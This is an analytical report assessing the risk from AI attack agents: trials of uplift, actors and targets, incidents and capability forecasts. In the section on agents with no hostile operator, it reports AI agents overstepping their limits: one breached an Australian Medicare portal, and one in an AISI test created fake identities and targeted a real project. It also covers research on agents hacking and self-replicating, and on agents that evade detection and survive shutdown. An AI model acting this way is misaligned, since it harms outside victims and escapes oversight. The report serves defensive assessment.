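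Later evidence supports the row on theft. Anthropic reports that one criminal operation stole login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

### Trials with human attackers

Case reports can't show what an attacker would have achieved without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of this question, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

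Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically experienced participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. If the two skill groups were equal in size, each comparison had about 39 people with AI and 39 without, and the margin of error could be as large as 22 points either way. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

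AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, so it may have mainly taught them the basics or kept them motivated. Safeguards also hindered the people with AI access, half of whom met refusals. Of those, 40% had to follow up at least three times.

These results went out of date within months, when Sperisen and colleagues found that newer agents could solve the same challenges almost unaided. The retest had no human participants, so it gives no new estimate of uplift. But anyone who can install one of these agents can now use it to solve challenges that almost no participant solved before, so a novice's uplift on those challenges must be close to the maximum.

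*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different pattern in a competition, where the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not, across 36 challenges. Agents made experienced teams considerably more productive, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The comparison was not randomised, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways. A plausible explanation for both findings is that novices gain most when an agent can do the whole task alone, while experts gain most when somebody has to steer it.

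### States and their suppliers

| Actor | Usual capacity | Main gain | Likely route to agents | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | OC4, occasionally OC5 | More operations at once | Own or domestic companies' models; theft | Fear of escalation; exposure of methods |
| Other capable states | OC3 to OC4 | Skills they cannot recruit | Open-weight models; commercial suppliers | Fear of retaliation; dependence on suppliers |
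| Contractors and spyware sellers | OC3 to OC4 | Cheaper exploits | Open-weight models; misuse of closed models | Sanctions; exposure of clients |
| Organised crime | OC3 | More victims, including smaller ones | Frameworks; stolen access to closed models | Laundering money; police |
| Low-skilled criminals and hacktivists | OC1 to OC2 | More difficult attacks | Free frameworks; resellers | Checking results; hiding their identity |
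| Terrorist groups | OC1 to OC2; OC3 if well resourced | Destructive attacks beyond their own skill | Open-weight models; sympathisers | Knowledge of the target; few specialists |

RAND's scale does not place contractors, less capable states or smaller terrorist groups, so those levels are estimates.

Leading states use cyberattacks to spy, prepare sabotage and support military operations. According to RUSI, the NCSC's chief executive has blamed hostile states for 75% of cyberattacks on British infrastructure.

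One Russian espionage operation shows what such a state gains. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Many of the group's targets were connected with Ukraine or its drone suppliers. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, its AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders could previously slow spies down by publishing a new detection, because the spies had to rework their tools by hand.

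That operation also shows the risk of depending on a foreign company's model, since Anthropic could observe the group's tools, its victims and the online name of one operator. A leading state would rather use a model that it controls or that a friendly company supplies. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations. It was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers were assisting with live operations. Western companies and governments publish most reports about attack agents, so the public record probably understates how much Western states use them.

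Fear of escalation still restrains these states. Russia deliberately keeps its cyber campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. An agent that spread beyond its intended target could cross that threshold without anyone deciding to.

Other capable states often have narrower aims. North Korea steals money, including about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. Iran's targets include people it considers a threat to the regime. Agents could give such states skills they struggle to recruit, but many already buy them. More than half of the world's governments have bought commercial hacking tools, according to NCSC figures in iPress.ua's *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*. Governments first used spyware such as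 Pegasus against journalists and opposition figures, but buyers increasingly use it against the financial sector and business leaders.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged it almost certain that companies selling hacking tools would build AI into them. Agents would make exploits cheaper to produce, but they could also reduce sales, since a customer with a good open-weight model has less reason to buy exploits. These companies are easier to sanction than criminal gangs because they have public reputations and bank accounts. The United States put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, on a trade blacklist in 2021.

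The boundaries between these actors are unclear. An analyst would struggle to say whether the Changsha students were contractors, criminals or trainees. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. The group's automated collection matched the interests of state intelligence, but all its hands-on break-ins were against Chinese victims.

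### Organised crime

Criminal groups want money, and agents let them pursue more victims at once. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers.

Some of the affiliates also stole their victims' keys to AI services. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the victim paid for the computing and the activity appeared to come from the victim's account. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. None of the attempts reached the model, but they show that some criminals are looking for more capable models.

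Many groups now find it harder to make money from a break-in than to carry one out. They still have to judge what stolen data is worth, persuade the victim to pay and launder the proceeds. The ARTEX agents that tried to steal cryptocurrency earned nothing. Large ransoms also attract police attention. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, US authorities recovered most of the bitcoin the company had paid. More break-ins will therefore not produce a proportional rise in successful extortion, at least until agents can do more of the work of getting paid. Attacks that take down a victim's systems still cause harm even if the attacker never collects a ransom.

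### Low-skilled criminals and hacktivists

The French-speaking hacktivist who exploited WordPress targeted 42 organisations, mainly political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen AI keys. The hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up supporters of the targeted political movement by name and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records.

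Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level hacktivist into an advanced threat. That may overstate how much the AI helped, because the hacktivist also built a custom scanning tool and may already have been a good programmer. But one person would probably have needed far longer to do all this without an agent.

Hacktivist groups can also be very large. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer force that gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks in 2022. Its volunteers mostly flooded Russian websites with traffic. If 1% of a similar group ran attack agents instead, that would be 3,000 people, many of whom would have little idea what their agents were doing.

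The laws of war may not do much to deter civilians from launching attack agents. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack for as long as they do so. But Saito and colleagues argue that, under the Red Cross's current guidance, someone who only configures and launches an autonomous agent would count as an indirect participant and keep that protection.

Low-skilled attackers tend to be bad at covering their tracks and at noticing when an agent has made up a result. These weaknesses do more to help the police catch them than to protect their first victims.

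### Terrorist groups

None of the agent campaigns described so far came from a terrorist group. These groups have generally had little hacking ability of their own and have relied on sympathisers. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into an American company's server and passed the details of about 1,300 US military and government personnel to Islamic State. An agent running on an open-weight model could reduce these groups' need for hackers like Ferizi.

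Terrorists have fewer reasons to hold back than criminals or states. They want publicity, have no ransom to launder and care less about retaliation than a state does. But a cyberattack that kills people usually requires detailed knowledge of a physical process, and a bomb or a vehicle is a simpler and more reliable way to cause fear. Terrorists' capability is likely to grow faster than their interest, so an assessor should rate the present likelihood of such attacks low and watch for signs of recruitment or experiments with agents.

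### Do states adopt first?

In a Just Security article, the IAPS researchers who defined the HACCA expect states to lead because autonomous operations are so valuable to them. They expect criminals to follow as models and control programs become cheaper, and say a mid-tier gang might "eventually" acquire skills that only elite government hackers have now.

Criminals soon adopted attack agents too. About eleven months after Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign, attackers were using ARTEX, which offered similar automation for free. Anthropic found that this kind of automation had spread to every class of actor it investigated. In November, the NCSC said attackers were combining frameworks like ARTEX with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

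However, the autumn attacks were mostly simple, whereas the IAPS forecast concerns sustained attacks on well-defended networks. Nobody has publicly documented a criminal group carrying out that kind of attack with an autonomous agent. Anthropic goes too far when it writes that criminals now differ from states mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Its evidence comes from people it caught, and it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models.

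How much attackers need stealth probably determines how early they adopt agents. A criminal attacking hundreds of poorly protected companies can tolerate an agent that often fails and is easily detected, while a spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for a year cannot. Defenders of ordinary businesses should therefore assume that criminals will adopt agents as early as states do. Defenders of hardened targets should still expect states to use agents first, and those first attacks may go unnoticed.

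### Agents with no hostile operator

Some agents have broken into systems without anyone wanting them to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

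In July, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its task during an AISI security test. It created fake identities and targeted a real software project outside the test. AISI reported no harm. The testers had given the agent internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products do this. But when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often.

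A runaway agent would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could break into a test server and install a working copy of an open-weight model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and the best open-weight model 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded 6% of the time. The servers were easy to break into and had no defences. The researchers also told the agents to replicate, so the results measure ability, not how often an agent would try this unprompted.

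An assessment should give these incidents their own row and treat them more like accidents than attacks. A formula that multiplies intent by capability would put the risk at zero, since nobody intends the harm. A better starting point is the number of agents in use:

Expected incidents per year = N × q

The expected number of intrusions a year is the number of tasks in which an agent could reach other people's systems, multiplied by the chance that any one of those tasks ends in an intrusion. With ten million tasks a year and a one-in-a-million chance, that would be ten intrusions. If use then grew tenfold while developers halved the chance, it would be 50. All these numbers are invented. Nobody has published a good estimate of the chance per task, but developers could produce one from their own logs.

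Estimates of vulnerability and consequence carry over from the other rows, because a weak password lets in both accidental and deliberate intruders. The likely victims differ, because an accidental intruder may enter any system that stands between it and its task, including one that no criminal or spy would bother with. Threats of sanctions or arrest won't deter it, but a developer that notices the problem can shut down a closed model. If someone deliberately releases a self-replicating agent, the attack belongs in that person's row, even if the agent later escapes their control.

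## What could attack agents hit, and where would the harm be greatest?

Attack agents help attackers most against badly protected systems that anyone can reach over the internet. The greatest losses would probably come from attacks on systems that many others depend on, such as shared software, login services and the office network of a large manufacturer. Physical sabotage is usually harder, but some industrial equipment has almost no protection.

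### Exposure, difficulty and consequence

To rank targets, a defender needs to estimate exposure, difficulty and consequence together. Exposure is whether an attacker can reach the system. Difficulty is how much skill and time the attacker then needs to cause real harm, and consequence is the size of that harm. Exposure and difficulty make up most of the vulnerability term in the risk formula.

Ranking targets by any single criterion gives poor results. A ranking based only on consequence would put nuclear command systems first, although very few attackers could get near one. Neglected hobby websites would come first if only exposure counted, but most hold nothing worth stealing.

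Defenders should consider how many targets a single method could reach, as well as how important each one is. On 12 October 2026, attackers took control of supermarket refrigeration systems, which would rank low on most lists of targets, at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets and heated them to 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that one shop in Normandy threw away €3,000 worth of food, while El Español's *De la industria al supermercado* (2026) puts the loss at some sites as high as €220,000 and the total at several tens of millions. Even a total of €20 million would average nearly €29,000 per affected store.

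Agents mainly make attacks easier, and they also find exposed systems that their owners have forgotten. They do little to increase the harm from any single break-in.

### How attackers get in now

Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four routes, according to ITPro's account of NCSC's 2026 annual review. Agents help with all four:

| Route | What agents make easier | What still protects |
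|---|---|---|
| Flaws in applications open to the public | Finding systems without the latest fix; building exploits from published fixes | Prompt updates; taking the application off the internet |
| Phishing | Writing a convincing message for each victim | Logins that a fake page cannot capture, such as passkeys |
| Misuse of valid accounts | Trying leaked passwords; working out what each account can reach | A second login step; narrow permissions |
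| Flaws in remote-access services | Finding forgotten services and their weak points | Closing unused services; prompt updates |

A few software flaws can cause many incidents. CPO Magazine reported that three flaws, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, accounted for 29 of the incidents in NCSC's 2025 review, or about 7% of the 429 that needed NCSC's support that year. Owners who install fixes quickly avoid most such attacks.

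The mix of attackers is different for Britain's critical infrastructure, where NCSC estimates that states were behind about 75% of more than 200 incidents in the year to May 2026, as RUSI reported. NCSC's chief executive warned in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* that some states are establishing footholds now for use in a later conflict. Such intruders try to avoid visible damage, so the number of past disruptions is a poor guide to how much disruption these states could cause.

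### Small organisations and public bodies

According to ITPro, 42% of the smallest businesses in the British government's 2025–26 survey reported a breach or attack, compared with 65% of medium-sized firms and 69% of large ones. Large firms have more staff to trick and more systems to attack. They are also better at noticing intrusions, so the true gap may be smaller.

Cheaper attack attempts make small firms more profitable targets, and their defences may also fall behind. According to techUK, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from using AI for defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. Only 25% of British businesses have a formal incident response plan.

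A small firm does have some advantages. If it rents its email and accounting software from a large provider, that provider installs the updates. Attackers also can't get much ransom from it. But a modest loss can hurt it badly. In a second wave of refrigeration attacks in November, a Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 of meat at one shop, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*.

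Public bodies are often just as short of security staff, but they hold records on whole populations and can't close for a month. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* (2026) counts 183 incidents in Scotland's public sector between 2018 and early 2026, about two a month. They ranged from brief floods of internet traffic to major network compromises.

### Identity and cloud services

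An administrator's account for a login or cloud service can give an attacker access to many other systems at once. The ConnectWise thief used one stolen credential to sign in at more than 300 organisations. Agents are well suited to this work because they can test thousands of accounts and quickly identify which ones provide useful access.

They aren't always necessary, though. The 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op reportedly came from groups that specialise in tricking people into giving them access. The attack on Marks & Spencer contributed to an estimated £300 million fall in operating profit, and the Co-op lost more than £200 million in sales, according to The Business Times.

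Central services give defenders one big advantage because the provider can see sign-ins across all its customers and cancel a stolen credential for everyone in minutes, which nobody can do for 700 separate refrigeration systems.

### PHP and other shared software

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind around 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 researchers disclosed two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider read passwords from a server's memory or take control of the server. The flaws are in PHP itself, so sites built with WordPress, Drupal or Joomla could all be vulnerable, as Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* explains.

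PHP's maintainers, a team of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known about the underlying problem for two years but at first didn't think it was a cause for concern, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Some of the issues had seemed too complex for anyone to exploit. Then researchers at Calif, OpenAI and Wiz separately found the flaws with the help of AI, and Calif had working exploits by early August, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Defenders have long ranked flaws partly by how hard they are to exploit, and many of those rankings may now be wrong.

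Amazon recorded attempted attacks four days before the flaws were disclosed, and attempts rose into the millions afterwards. It is unclear how the early attackers knew about the flaws or whether they used AI.

The known damage is small compared with the number of attempts. To take control of a server, an attacker has to know exactly which version and build of PHP it runs. As of 24 October, the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack. Researchers later saw an attacker run code on a decoy server, but the researchers had set up that server to favour attackers, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The precautions also caused disruption. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely to install updates safely, and the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

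The danger will last for years because many owners can't easily update. At the time of the disclosure, 73% of PHP installations ran versions without active support, and the security service VirusTotal counted more than five million internet addresses running PHP. If the 73% applied to those addresses, about 3.65 million would lack active support, and an attacker who compromised 1% of them would control 36,500 servers.

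Shared software also lets defenders protect many targets at once. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protection for its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the disclosure. Filtering gives owners time to install the fix but doesn't fully replace it.

### From the office network to the machinery

Operational technology usually has more layers of protection than a website. An intruder in a power company's office network can read its email and lock its files. To damage equipment, the intruder still has to:

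- cross into a separate control network;
- work out which device controls what;
- find commands that would do lasting harm;
- get past physical safeguards, such as relief valves, that work whatever the computer orders.

Staff may also notice the attack and run the plant by hand. Agents can already help with the first two steps, and one has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of such an attack. A real plant has its own layout, equipment and history, which an agent would have to learn without setting off alarms.

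On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, explains that the farms' remote-access devices accepted logins from the internet without two-factor authentication, and that the controllers behind them had default passwords. The attackers damaged those controllers, so grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Even if all the affected farms had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

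At the heat and power plant, signs of intrusion went back several months, and the attackers had gained access to highly privileged accounts. They tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska later found that the attackers had also affected a second heat and power plant. According to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*, investigators linked the campaign to a Russian-connected group.

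The sabotage at the farms doesn't look like the work of an agent. The attackers damaged devices in order of network address, and when an attempt failed, they didn't go on to the next device in that part of the network. A simple script would do this, but an agent would probably have tried something else.

Attackers can also stop a physical service without reaching the machinery. In May 2021 a ransomware gang got into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast. The company shut down its pipeline because it feared the attack would spread, and drivers in several states ran short of petrol. Separating the office network from the control network protects the machinery, but the service may still stop if the company can't operate safely without its office computers.

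The French refrigerators had none of these layers. Their controllers were connected directly to the internet with default passwords, according to the head of the NCSC. The attackers needed little knowledge of the process, because a supermarket employee can change the same settings. Martin (2026) reports in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that the attacks spoiled food and caused at least 15 fires. The November wave reached 23 ICA shops in Sweden but didn't affect the chain's central computers, because the shops had connected their refrigeration outside the company's network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. ICA's central security team could therefore do little to protect the refrigeration.

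### Why old equipment is hard to fix

Industrial equipment can last for decades, but its maker may support the software for only a few years. Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the French controllers, ended support for one model in 2016 and another in 2021, according to Báo Mới. The security firm Dragos found that the manufacturer offered no fix or workaround for 26% of the warnings about industrial flaws in 2025. Engineers designed much of this equipment for closed networks, and owners later put it online so technicians could work remotely.

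Even a good fix may not reach the machines that need it. Two months before the French attack, the security firm Claroty announced flaws in a newer Danfoss controller. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that Danfoss fixed that product but apparently not the older ones.

British and French officials disagree about whether the attackers used flaws of this kind. Britain's cyber minister blamed known vulnerabilities, but the head of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, told the French Senate that the attackers had not exploited the published flaws and blamed weak passwords and direct internet connections. ANSSI investigated the attack, so its account is more credible. If ANSSI is right, disconnecting the controllers from the internet would have saved the food, even without updates, which would not have been enough on their own.

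Some owners don't know that their equipment is online. Others may have decided that replacing it would cost more than an attack, a researcher at the security firm Forescout told Bloomberg. That may be sensible for a shop that expects to lose €3,000, but when thousands of shops make the same choice, one attacker can disrupt a country's food supply. Forescout still found nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems online in the week before the November wave, three weeks after the first attack.

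### What past attacks cost

| Attack | Main effect | Estimated loss | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Wiped computers at companies around the world | About $10 billion, according to the White House | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Stopped a major fuel pipeline for several days | Ransom of about $4.4 million, plus the cost of the shutdown | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Stopped car production for about five weeks | £1.9 billion, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit | No public evidence |
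| Polish energy sector, December 2025 | Cut remote contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms | No public total | No sign that an agent ran it; AI may have helped write malware |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Spoiled food at about 700 shops | Tens of millions of euros | No public evidence |

The NCSC's director of operations said of the French attack that "this wasn't an AI attack", according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Six days later France blamed an Iranian military unit, but that did not change the method, which was simple enough to work without AI. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* reports that in 2023 the same unit used default passwords to get into controllers at American water facilities and displayed political messages on their screens.

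The two largest losses came from attacks on ordinary business computers. NotPetya first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then moved through the networks of multinational companies that used the software. The estimated £1.9 billion loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack includes losses at thousands of suppliers and other firms that depended on its factories.

### AI developers' own systems

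Stolen weights from a leading closed model would help an attacker against every other kind of target. The criminal who searched for an unreleased Claude model never reached it. Agents let an attacker test a developer's suppliers, cloud accounts and employees for weaknesses at once. Developers also run powerful agents inside their own networks, and an agent with broad permissions could cause damage there by mistake or help an intruder who takes control of it.

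These companies can afford good security teams, and their models' size makes them harder to steal quickly. A file as large as Kimi K3's weights, about 1.4 terabytes, would take 31 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second, but under 20 minutes at 10 gigabits. A developer that strictly limits outgoing traffic therefore has much longer to notice a theft. The limit doesn't protect smaller secrets, such as passwords or training methods.

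### Military command systems and nuclear escalation

Military command systems are the hardest of these targets to reach. They are largely separate from the public internet, and much American nuclear command equipment is so old that it has few connections to attack. Modernisation could bring nuclear systems some of the same exposure as old refrigeration controllers, which are dangerous because they are online.

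The IAPS researchers who defined the HACCA argue that highly autonomous agents could start a nuclear crisis by accident. Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents make attacks on military systems cheaper, so states carry out more of them.
2. Nuclear forces share satellites, networks and commercial software with conventional forces.
3. An attack meant for a conventional system spreads to a nuclear one, or appears to target it.
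4. The other side takes this as preparation for a first strike on its nuclear weapons.
5. Its leaders have too little time to check and feel that they must use those weapons or lose them.

The researchers don't expect states to escalate deliberately. They accept that decades of hacking between rivals have rarely led to serious escalation, and that no state treated NotPetya as a reason for war.

The fourth and fifth steps are the weakest. Leaders who discover an intruder in a computer network can look for missiles, call the other side and wait. The usual evidence for time pressure is that a Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, but that countdown starts only when sensors detect a launch. The argument is much stronger if the attack disables the warning sensors during a crisis, because leaders then can't check for missiles.

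The third step is doubtful for the most capable states, which are best placed to know which systems support nuclear weapons and have strong reasons to avoid them. It is more plausible for a state that relies on an agent for hacking skill but lacks the intelligence-gathering to know what it is attacking.

Suppose one in a hundred operations touched a nuclear system, one in a hundred of those came during a crisis, and one in a hundred of those led to a nuclear exchange. Each operation would then carry a one-in-a-million risk of a nuclear exchange, and 10,000 operations a year would bring the annual risk to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they illustrate why the number of operations matters even if each one is very unlikely to go wrong. States that use agents against military networks should limit where those agents can spread, especially in a crisis.

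### Which actors gain most against which targets

The table below rates how much agents change what each actor could do to each target over roughly the next year. The ratings are judgements, and a low rating doesn't mean a target is safe. A leading state can already break into most small companies, for example, so agents change little there.

Organised criminals gain a lot in three columns because they can profit from many easy break-ins. Low-skilled attackers gain against the same easy targets but are less able to exploit complicated cloud systems. The biggest change for leading states and the companies that sell hacking tools is in finding new flaws in shared software.

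The rating for attacks by other capable states on operational technology is the least certain of the large ratings. Iran has repeatedly attacked such equipment, and agents could supply industrial skills it lacks, but nobody has seen an agent do this in a real plant. Agents with no hostile operator are most likely to cause trouble at AI developers, which run the most capable agents and often test them before anyone else.

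| Actor | Online systems with known flaws | Small organisations and public bodies | Identity and cloud services | Shared software | Operational technology | AI developers | Military command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | Some | Little | Some | **Large** | Some | Some | Some |
| Other capable states | **Large** | Some | Some | Some | **Large** | Some | Some |
| Contractors and spyware sellers | Some | Little | Some | **Large** | Little | Little | Little |
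| Organised crime | **Large** | **Large** | **Large** | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Low-skilled criminals and hacktivists | **Large** | **Large** | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Terrorist groups | Some | Some | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Agents with no hostile operator | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little | **Large** | Little |

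## When will more capable attack agents arrive, and how good have forecasts been?

Simple projections suggest that between 2029 and 2033 agents will become able to do attack work that would take an expert half a working year, and recent evidence favours the earlier dates. Several forecasts made since 2024 underestimated how quickly agents' capabilities would improve, but there is little sign that forecasts have underestimated the pace of harm.

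### From a doubling time to a date

To extrapolate a date, an analyst first works out how often the time horizon must double to reach a target, and then multiplies by the doubling time:

Doublings needed = log₂(target length ÷ present length)

Waiting time = doublings needed × doubling time

In the first half of 2026, Lyptus Research estimated that the best models had a 50% chance of completing an attack task that takes an expert three hours. A 1,000-hour task, which would take one expert 25 working weeks, is about 333 times as long, so reaching it would require about 8.4 doublings (log₂ 333). The table counts from April 2026.

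| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Wait | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 months | METR's software tasks since late 2024 | 35 months | March 2029 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus's attack tasks since 2024 | 48 months | April 2030 |
| 9.8 months | Lyptus's attack tasks since 2019 | 82 months | February 2033 |

The date varies by almost four years depending on which of the three rates is used. The 9.8-month rate is the least useful for planning, because every estimate that starts in 2024 is much faster.

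The choice of target matters less. Ten professionals working for three months, roughly an OC3 operation, put in about 5,000 hours. Raising the target to that level adds 2.3 doublings, or 13 months at the middle rate. That target may be too strict, since a team's work divides into shorter tasks that agents could do separately.

These horizons are for a 50% success rate, and an attacker who needs 80% would have to wait longer. With the success curve used earlier (β = 0.7), a model's 80% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon, so the extra wait would be 2.9 doublings, or 16 months at the middle rate.

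The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took 5.7 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the 48-month wait would shrink to 33 months. A single jump in capability would have a smaller effect. If a model tripled the horizon overnight and the old trend then resumed, the date would come forward by 1.6 doublings, or nine months. After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend in spring 2026, AISI could not tell whether doubling times were shrinking or capability had jumped once. It also warned that its data could not show when AI would reach a particular threshold, or how agents would perform against defended company networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

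### The IAPS estimate of 2028 to 2030

In March 2026 the IAPS researchers used a similar extrapolation to estimate that a HACCA, their term for an agent that can run an OC3 operation without supervision, would become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They assumed that doubling times would stay at seven months for software tasks and eight months for attack tasks, and that the test tasks were a good proxy for what a HACCA must do.

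The first assumption already looks too cautious, since AISI had cut its estimate in February from 8 months to 4.7. Rescaled to the faster rate, the IAPS researchers' window runs from about April 2027 to December 2028.

The second assumption probably makes their dates too early. A HACCA must also obtain its own computing power, avoid detection and survive attempts to shut it down, and the tests behind the doubling times barely cover these skills. Evasion has improved very little on Irregular's tests. Because a HACCA needs all of these skills, it will arrive only when the slowest-improving one is good enough.

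The two errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, so 2028 to 2030 remains a reasonable guess for when agents will meet the full definition. Agents that can carry out the attack but need a person to rent the servers will probably arrive sooner.

### Official forecasts, in order

In January 2024, NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging by early 2026, but thought that more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Its chief executive at the time, Lindy Cameron, called the change "evolutionary, not revolutionary", according to Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*. NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and told readers to keep that assumption under review.

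In May 2025, NCSC judged it "unlikely to 2027" that anyone would develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks", and expected that skilled people would have to stay "in the loop". It thought that access to AI-enabled intrusion tools was highly likely to widen, and that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation was almost certain to shrink. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely."

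In an April 2026 open letter to business leaders, the UK government told companies to prepare for frontier models' capabilities to "rapidly increase over the next year", but gave no probability.

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They described AI as "rapidly transforming cyber risk" and spoke of months, not years. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could keep these capabilities from malicious actors. The same month, RUSI reported NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

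Alongside its annual review of 3 November 2026, NCSC judged it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers would use AI-powered malware against British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. NCSC's technical report, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), examines current trends and makes projections to 2028. In the review itself, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, also warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months.

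In December 2026, after the Zero Energy results, NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027", according to Help Net Security. He based this on open models lagging the frontier by four to six months.

### Scoring them

The table also includes AISI's prediction about its own test. The probabilities come from the British intelligence yardstick, which NCSC explicitly used in 2024 and 2025. Speeches and blog posts may use the yardstick's terms more loosely.

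| Forecast | Stated probability | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced uses before 2025 (NCSC, January 2024) | 65 to 75% | Correct, on the public record |
| More attacks with greater impact within two years (NCSC, January 2024) | 95% or more | Serious attacks rose; AI's part in the rise is unknown |
| No fully automated advanced attacks "to 2027" (NCSC, May 2025) | 65 to 75% | Cannot be scored |
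| Wider access to AI-enabled intrusion tools (NCSC, May 2025) | 80 to 90% | Correct |
| Less time between disclosure and exploitation by 2027 (NCSC, May 2025) | 95% or more | Probably correct, but the evidence is individual cases |
| Change within months (Five Eyes, June 2026) | None | Cannot be scored without a defined event |
| AI exploits old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028 (NCSC, June 2026) | 55 to 75% | Open |
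| No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy (AISI, before the results) | None published | Wrong |
| AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (NCSC, November 2026) | 80 to 90% | Open |
| Unprecedented rise in incidents within months (Horne, November 2026) | "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick | Open |
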